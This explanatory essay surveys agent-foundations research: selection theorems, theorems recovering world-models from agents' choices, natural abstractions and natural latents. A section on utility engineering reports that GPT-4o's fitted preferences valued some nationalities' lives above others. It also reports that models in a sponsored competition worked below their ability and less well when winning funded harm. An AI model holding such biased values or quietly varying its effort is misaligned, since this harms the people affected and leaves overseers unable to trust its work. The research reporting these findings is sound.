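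A researcher might apply the Gooder Regulator Theorem to a neural network by treating the training data as X, the network's weights as M and a new problem as Y. But real networks are not exactly optimal, and there is no obvious reason why one with spare capacity would discard every irrelevant detail of its training data. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth called the limit on memory somewhat artificial, since the theorem imposes it without describing a selection process that would produce it.

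### Reactions to the programme

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, pointed to *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, which he wrote with a colleague. It classifies the possible type signatures of a goal by which part of the boundary between agent and environment the goal concerns. It contains no selection theorems, but Wentworth thought it explained type signatures much better than his own post did.

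When Rohin Shah summarized the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, he first presented selection theorems as a guide to the agents people will build. Wentworth was more interested in humans. He thought the argument that evolution would give humans utility functions had the right form and failed only because existing coherence theorems assume too much, such as that agents have no internal state. Shah added that coherence arguments need a further assumption, for example that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Otherwise, an agent that keeps losing money might like losing it.

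Shah also asked how such theorems would help solve alignment, beyond showing whether there is a problem. Wentworth answered that attempts to learn human values had stalled for lack of well-founded assumptions about what values are, and that selection theorems could supply those assumptions. He added that researchers could use the theorems to work out what to look for inside a trained network that might contain an agent with goals of its own. Shah revised his summary but remained more interested in studying particular routes to advanced AI.

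In a later review, the commenter DragonGod considered this the most promising approach in agent foundations but questioned its focus on agents. Language models that have only learned to predict text are powerful without looking much like agents, so DragonGod wanted theorems about whatever kinds of systems optimization produces. About two years after the original post, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had seen little research on selection theorems since, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that stage.

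### Recovering a world-model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem of the kind Wentworth wanted. They asked whether an agent can pursue long-term goals without learning how its environment works. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can see the current state and can eventually reach any other. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

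They proved that the agent's policy, meaning its choice of action for every goal and history, then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and n = 100, the error is at most 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.092 for one that is half as successful. Even the less successful agent must therefore encode an accurate model if it keeps that success rate on long enough goals.

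The proof includes a method for extracting the model. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. A researcher asks the agent to press it 20 times and gives it two ways to succeed: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If r is 2, a good agent chooses more than 2 openings, and if r is 12, it chooses at most 12. An optimal agent switches at r = 6, which gives an estimate of 6/20, or 0.3. The researcher only needs to know what the agent would choose for each r, so nobody has to press the button.

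In an experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They also proved that agents concerned only with the next state need no world-model, since even an optimal policy for such goals gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

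In this method, the researcher sets the agent's goals, so only its beliefs have to be inferred. This avoids the problem of the two commuters with umbrellas, who made the same choices despite having different beliefs and preferences. Researchers can't assign goals to a bacterium in the same way. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that a policy can encode a model without the agent using it to plan. For example, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy their theorem.

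They cite Wentworth only for his criticism of Conant and Ashby. Their work continues research that Richens and Tom Everitt began with a theorem about agents that adapt to new environments.

### Nayebi's theorems

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent has to learn if it sees only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extend their result in that direction. Nayebi cites Wentworth for the idea of a selection theorem and uses the term in his subtitle. He assumes only low average regret, where regret is the fraction by which an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. He also allows the agent to choose at random.

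In Nayebi's tests, the agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. If the event has probability p, an agent that bets wrong with probability w has a regret of w × 4m/(1 + 2m), where m = |p − ½| is the distance between p and even odds. A regret of 0.05 allows wrong bets about 6% of the time when p is 0.9, but 27.5% of the time when p is 0.55. Low regret therefore requires good predictions only when one outcome is clearly more likely.

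Another theorem shows that an agent with low enough average regret can't confuse many pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for different bets. Suppose a robot can be at either of two junctions that look identical. Turning left leads to a charger 90% of the time at one and 10% of the time at the other. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the routes it took to get there, it has to bet the same way at both junctions, and its regret averages at least 0.44 across them.

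Yes-or-no bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an optimal agent bets yes at both 60% and 90%. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With 10 lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the typical error could be as high as 0.15, so guaranteeing fairly precise beliefs requires very low regret.

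Unlike the Gooder Regulator Theorem, these results don't assume exact optimality or minimal memory. Their conclusion is also weaker, since they show only that memory preserves at least the distinctions the tests require. The tests must also include enough cases where the answer is clearly yes and enough where it is clearly no, because otherwise an agent that always bets yes could do well. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

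Wentworth also derives what he calls informational modularity for cases where the tests fall into separate groups. The proof shows that the agent's memory must keep the distinctions each group needs, but not that separate parts of the agent store them. He had hoped to explain a more physical kind of modularity, such as distinct components for goals, world-models and search.

### What training can find

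Nayebi's theorems and those of Richens and colleagues assume that training has succeeded, so they don't have to describe it. An engineer who measures low regret in an agent can apply them however the agent was produced. But the theorems don't give the probability that training will produce such an agent, or show whether it will produce a planner or something closer to a table of answers.

In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth argued that theorems about optimal behaviour would not be enough, and that the important results would concern optima that are broad and robust. An optimum is broad if small changes to the design do little harm. Evolution is unlikely to reach an excellent design if every similar genome is unfit, and training neural networks through small adjustments has the same problem. A robust optimum still works after a small change in the environment.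 In simulations, modular systems had evolved when their goals varied in a modular way, but Wentworth knew of no general theorem that explained this.

Wentworth gave several arguments that broad optima should be modular. The most plausible is that many changes inside a module don't affect its output to the rest of the system, so there are many ways to alter the design without harming it. Another argument relies on a calculation that supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose performance falls by ½(ax² + 2cxy + by²) when two parameters differ from their optimal values by x and y, with c measuring their interaction. The settings that lose less than ε form an ellipse with area 2πε/√(ab − c²). With a = b = 1, raising c from 0 to 0.8 makes this area two-thirds larger. Wentworth correctly observed that interaction reduces ab − c², but he mistakenly concluded that this makes the peak narrower.

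Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell studied the learning process directly. They took learning algorithms designed for problems where only the chosen action matters, and proved results about how those algorithms behave when the outcome also depends on the probabilities with which the agent chooses each action. When Linsefors told Wentworth about their paper, he agreed that this was a selection theorem. It is closer to what the programme needs than another proof about optimal agents, though it covers much simpler learners than today's language models.

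### Utility functions fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to extract utility functions from real neural networks. They don't discuss Wentworth in their review of related work and seem to have arrived at the question independently, through decision theory and economics. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which each model preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

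Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better, and fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed preference cycles in the largest. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, which is some evidence of a matching internal structure. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

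The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not show incomplete preferences by declining to choose. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a committee with vetoes could also give decisive answers when forced to choose. Its vetoes would show up only when it was offered a swap for something it already had. The experiment therefore can't establish that a single utility function describes these models better than Wentworth's committee does.

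Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cautions economists against treating language models as ordinary utility maximizers, partly because other researchers have questioned whether the models' preferences are stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment context.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a more direct test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know the promised outcome preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from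 chance.

The models could have done better work, since what they produced when explicitly encouraged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded somewhat to the promised outcomes. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. The fitted utilities therefore predict how a model answers questions about its preferences, but Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that they affect the quality of its work.

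## How to identify beliefs and wants in a physical system

Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers, but with *E. coli* they can study only its movements and chemistry. If someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of these bacteria, the cells soon gather around it. On AXRP, Wentworth used this behaviour to explain why biologists describe the cell as an agent.

### What the chemistry would have to show

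The water contains more sugar closer to the cube. A cell is so small that its measurements of the concentration are very noisy, so it has to track them over time. Sensor molecules on its surface respond to sugar, and the response fades if the concentration stays the same, so the cell's chemistry registers whether the concentration is rising or falling. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

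To extract a world-model from this, researchers would have to find a quantity inside the cell that encodes the probability that it is swimming towards sugar, then check whether each new reading changes that quantity roughly as Bayes' rule requires. To extract the cell's wants, they would have to find out what it gives up for sugar, such as how much of a harmful chemical it will swim through. As with the two commuters and their umbrellas, beliefs and wants are hard to separate. A cell that tumbles at the first weak sign of falling sugar may be quick to conclude that it is going the wrong way, or it may have more to lose if it is.

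In 2022 Wentworth knew of no good way to derive goals or beliefs from biologists' models of the cell. He compared the problem to the one Isaac Newton faced when he had to work out force, mass and acceleration together. The simple law connecting them was the sign that Newton had found the right concepts. Wentworth expected that agency, optimization and world-models would have to be worked out together in the same way.

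### The intentional stance

A commenter on the October 2019 post objected that there may be no such thing as *the* wants of *E. coli*. The objection draws on philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In the commenter's view, people say a bacterium wants sugar because this is a convenient way to think about a complicated world. Several such descriptions may each have advantages, with none clearly best.

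We can't choose between the models by predictive accuracy either. A simulation of every molecule might predict the cell best, but it would contain nothing that anyone would call a want. The commenter also pointed out that treating a person as an agent gives some idea of what they want but hardly helps to predict the text they are about to write. Choosing the model that predicts best for its size wouldn't show where the agent ends, because a good compact model of a person would also do well at predicting the person together with their phone.

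The essay *the artificial intentional stance* adds that the psychological models people use have changed over history, so the need for efficient prediction has not led them to a single model. It also argues that nobody can simply add wants to a physical description of the world. When someone wants to eat a strawberry, "eat" and "strawberry" are human-scale concepts, and a model that describes the strawberry in terms of particles leaves out what the person wants. Extracting someone's wants therefore requires extracting the concepts those wants are about.

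jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, likewise holds that whether a system is an agent is not a fact independent of the observer. Hallgren treats talk of agents as a form of compression that people choose for its predictive power in a given context, and McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, develop a mathematical version of Dennett's idea for random processes with inputs and outputs. One reader answered jbkjr that no fact about whether anything is anything else is independent of the observer. If so, agency is no worse off than other concepts, and the useful comparison is with something like temperature. Physicists choose to describe a gas by its temperature, but they could not have chosen just any number.

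### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth answered that some systems satisfy the equations of a given probabilistic model and others do not, whoever is looking. He had already worked out a small example. A seismologist with no training in statistics gives each earthquake sensor one score for going off and another for staying silent, then adds up the scores. This procedure is equivalent to a naive Bayes model, which assumes that the sensors err independently of one another. In such a model, the evidence from separate sensors adds up:

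log-odds of an earthquake = prior log-odds + the sum, over all sensors, of ln[P(reading | earthquake) / P(reading | no earthquake)].

The seismologist is using this model unknowingly, even if the scores are badly chosen. To test any other system, a researcher takes its output f for sensor readings x₁, x₂ and so on, and looks for a constant c and functions G, g₁, g₂ and so on that satisfy

G(f(x₁, x₂, …)) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

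for every possible set of readings. An alarm that rings when exactly one of two sensors goes off fails this test. On the right-hand side, the value for neither sensor plus the value for both must equal the sum of the values for each sensor alone. The alarm is silent in the first two cases and rings in the other two, so G must give silence and ringing the same value. The only solution is one in which the alarm says nothing about earthquakes.

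When a commenter pointed out that such empty solutions always exist, Wentworth replied that he had left out the assumptions needed to exclude them because he was not yet sure which were right. The test can show that a system fits a type of model, but not how confident the system is or what its beliefs are about. Suppose the seismologist's scores add up to 2 and the prior odds are even. If this total is read directly as log-odds, the chance of an earthquake is 88%. But the equation still holds if G and all the other functions are doubled, and the same total then gives 98%. The equation also doesn't determine whether the hidden variable is an earthquake or a passing train.

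Wentworth also said that a system that roughly satisfies the equations has roughly that world-model. This begins to answer Ngo's question about what "approximates" means, but someone still has to decide how closely a system must satisfy the equations to count.

His other answer was that good abstractions are rare. The Navier–Stokes equations describe a fluid by dividing it into small cells and tracking only averages in each, such as density and momentum. A cell's averages can be predicted from those of neighbouring cells and general properties of the fluid. If a physicist also tracks how skewed the molecules' speeds are, predicting the skew may require still finer statistics, which require others in turn. If the physicist instead discards the density and momentum of some cells, the model has to allow for many possible flows everywhere else. A description with slightly more or less detail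 therefore works much worse. Wentworth expected the description of humans as agents with wants to be self-contained in the same way, and expected few other descriptions to work nearly as well.

This is a good answer to the claim that many descriptions would do about equally well. Few descriptions are self-contained, and whether one is depends on the fluid, not on the physicist's tastes. But this doesn't show that the self-contained description of a bacterium includes wants. "Swim while sugar rises, tumble when it falls" may be nearly self-contained, and it includes neither beliefs nor wants. Descriptions of the person and of the person with a phone might also both be self-contained. Wentworth's expectation about humans was a prediction that needed testing.

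### The natural abstraction hypothesis

By 2021, Wentworth had developed this reply into the natural abstraction hypothesis, which consists of three claims. First, the information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than a full description of the system. Second, a wide variety of minds learn approximately the same summaries of that information. Third, these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language. If all three claims are true, a capable AI will already have something close to the human concept of a tree, and people will be able to find it.

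Wentworth first tested the claim about the amount of information. In a randomly linked network of variables, he took two distant regions of 110 variables each and found that the relation between them had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. Rohin Shah noted that this gives little evidence about human concepts, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

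Wentworth also suggested simulating ordinary objects and calculating how small changes in their starting state affect their later state. He predicted that the directions of greatest influence would correspond to the objects people recognize. A volunteer built a particle simulation to test this, but the calculated influences grew without limit even when the objects looked stable. The volunteer suspected a bug or hidden chaos in the particles' motion. Wentworth agreed that the system didn't seem like it should be chaotic, but thought any chaos was more likely to be microscopic than at the scale of whole objects.

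Commenters doubted that minds converge so closely. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists assumed that this island was a refuge for emergencies, though it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above.

Wentworth replied to such cases that needs and values influence which abstractions a mind uses, but not which ones are available. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but nobody has a natural concept that is only slightly different from snow. If such near-copies existed, he argued, people could not learn a word from a few examples. When another commenter suggested that concepts should vary continuously with a mind's values and training, he compared concepts to clusters of points on a graph. Different algorithms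 draw slightly different boundaries around the clusters, but they find one of a few possible groupings.

The navigators are a harder case than snow because they and the anthropologists could observe the same sea. Wentworth's reply can still account for them, since the two groups had different tasks. But by the same reasoning, an AI trained for its own tasks might not use the concepts people want it to use, even if the AI and people draw on the same set of concepts. Another commenter thought this was a greater danger for "justice" than for "tree", because justice probably depends on human social instincts and their evolutionary history.

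### Information that travels far

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line. Each player can lose some of the message but cannot restore what an earlier player lost. In a very long line, information reaches the end only if nearly every player passes it on intact. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem extends this to physical systems, where information must be approximately conserved to travel far through space or time.

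His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision multiplied it by ten, an error of one part in ten billion would ruin the prediction after ten collisions. Soon the only useful information left is the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is true for any observer who starts with some uncertainty, even a superintelligent one. So for gases, Wentworth has a strong answer to the view that a summary is only a convenience for the observer.

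### Two batches of coin flips

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two minds can be sure of translating between their different concepts. A latent is a variable, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't observed directly. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and at first considers every possible bias equally likely. Mediation requires the two batches to be independent once she knows the latent, and the coin's bias meets this condition exactly. Without knowing the bias, she would expect about 700 heads in the second batch after seeing 700 in the first, but if she knows it, she learns nothing more about the second batch from the first. Redundancy requires each batch to be enough by itself to determine the latent. The bias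 meets this condition approximately, because Carol can estimate it to within about 3 percentage points from 1,000 flips.

Other variables meet only one condition. Which side the coin favors is redundant, because either batch will almost certainly show it unless the coin is nearly fair. But it does not mediate, because a coin that favors heads could have a bias anywhere between about 50% and 100%, so the first batch still helps to predict the second. A complete record of the first batch does mediate, since someone who has it can learn nothing more about that batch from the second. But it isn't redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch.

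Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Whatever the two batches have in common must pass through the mediator, so the mediator contains it. They also calculate how closely this holds for the coin. If Carol sees only the second batch, her uncertainty about which side was more common in the first averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows only the bias has an average uncertainty about this of at most about 0.12 bits, twice Carol's.

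### What the translation guarantee covers

The main result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world and agree on how to divide it into those parts. Each uses latent variables that fully account for the relation between the two parts. Alice can be certain that Bob's latents determine hers, whichever ones he uses, if and only if hers are natural.

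The "only if" half has a short proof. Bob might use the complete record of either batch as his latent. For Alice's latent to be recoverable in both cases, each batch must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the theorem, but the proven error bound grows with the number of separate observations, so it helps to group a thousand rolls of a die into two batches of 500.

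Willard Van Orman Quine argued that theories with entirely different contents can make identical predictions, and the 2019 commenter made a similar point about bacteria. Wentworth and Lorell show that, in some cases, agreement on predictions does restrict what information a mind contains, though not how the mind organizes it. If Bob stores the complete record of the first batch, he has enough information to estimate the bias but may never do so. Many systems also have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts share some quantity that each fully determines, and are independent given that quantity.

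In *E. coli*, the local concentration of sugar is a plausible candidate. Given the concentration, readings from two halves of the cell's surface might be nearly independent. But the readings are so noisy that each half might give only a poor estimate of the concentration, which would weaken the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to the cell only if the cell's internal state accounts for the relation between the readings. Even a perfect result would identify something the cell has information about but not what it wants, because neither condition refers to wants or actions.

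### The 2025 plan and its critics

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth still relies on ordinary physical systems for feedback. He aims to understand abstraction and agency well enough to look inside an AI, find a concept that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI's search towards it. He calls natural latents a major foothold but says the main work of 2025 was looking for the next one.

Some researchers start from physical systems such as the gas and examine which of their properties make some summaries better than others. Natural latents can indicate which variables belong in a high-level law, but they reveal little about the law itself. They also don't explain how best to represent those variables, or why so many technical descriptions are diagrams of boxes joined by lines. A commenter suggested that the diagrams reflect limits on what people can follow. To explain why methanol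 freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, people run a simulation because a diagram would need far too many arrows. If that is right, the popularity of such diagrams is poor evidence about which descriptions are natural.

The other line of research starts from trained networks. Researchers would train several kinds of network on images or video of the physical world, work out how each represents it, and look for what the representations have in common. Wentworth considers this line much less developed. He and Lorell see signs of convergence, because people can interpret many features inside networks and engineers can often merge separate networks. But he has no general account of how networks come to represent structure in the world, and he would need one to identify a network's concepts reliably.

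He expects this to require singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning. A commenter objected that the theory's basic form describes a learner that considers every possible setting of a network's parameters, whereas real training moves in small steps from one setting to the next. Such training can find a complicated mechanism if each piece is useful by itself, but it may take impossibly long if 1,000 pieces must be in place before any of them helps. The concepts a network learns would then depend on the route training took as well as on the world.

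Another commenter compared Wentworth to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticized for leaping from a few particulars to the most general axioms instead of climbing gradually through lower and middle ones. The commenter thought that natural latents lump together importantly different things, such as a particular rigid object and the category "tree", and that researchers should first study individual words in detail. They said they had not followed the work closely since summer 2024.

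Another commenter agreed, and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. They guessed that at least 10,000 people had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell. The first critic strongly disagreed with that guess and ranked Wentworth third among thinkers on the philosophy of alignment.

In 2019, Wentworth gave the same kind of reason as Bacon for studying real systems, so the criticism is that he has not followed his own advice far enough. This criticism does not affect the theorem, which holds wherever its conditions do. Wentworth could also answer that the mathematics is meant to cover both objects and categories. The energy of a gas connects its state at different times, and the typical features of trees connect one tree with another. But a condition that both cases satisfy may leave out what distinguishes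 them, and two batches of coin flips are too simple to show whether it does.

The critic who cited Bacon also doubted that an AI would find concepts such as love and humour as natural as people do, since these may depend on how a human mind works. This doubt matters more for alignment than the example of trees. Wentworth's best-understood abstractions are physical quantities that leave the same trace in many places, and he has not yet shown that what a person or a bacterium wants is an abstraction of that kind.
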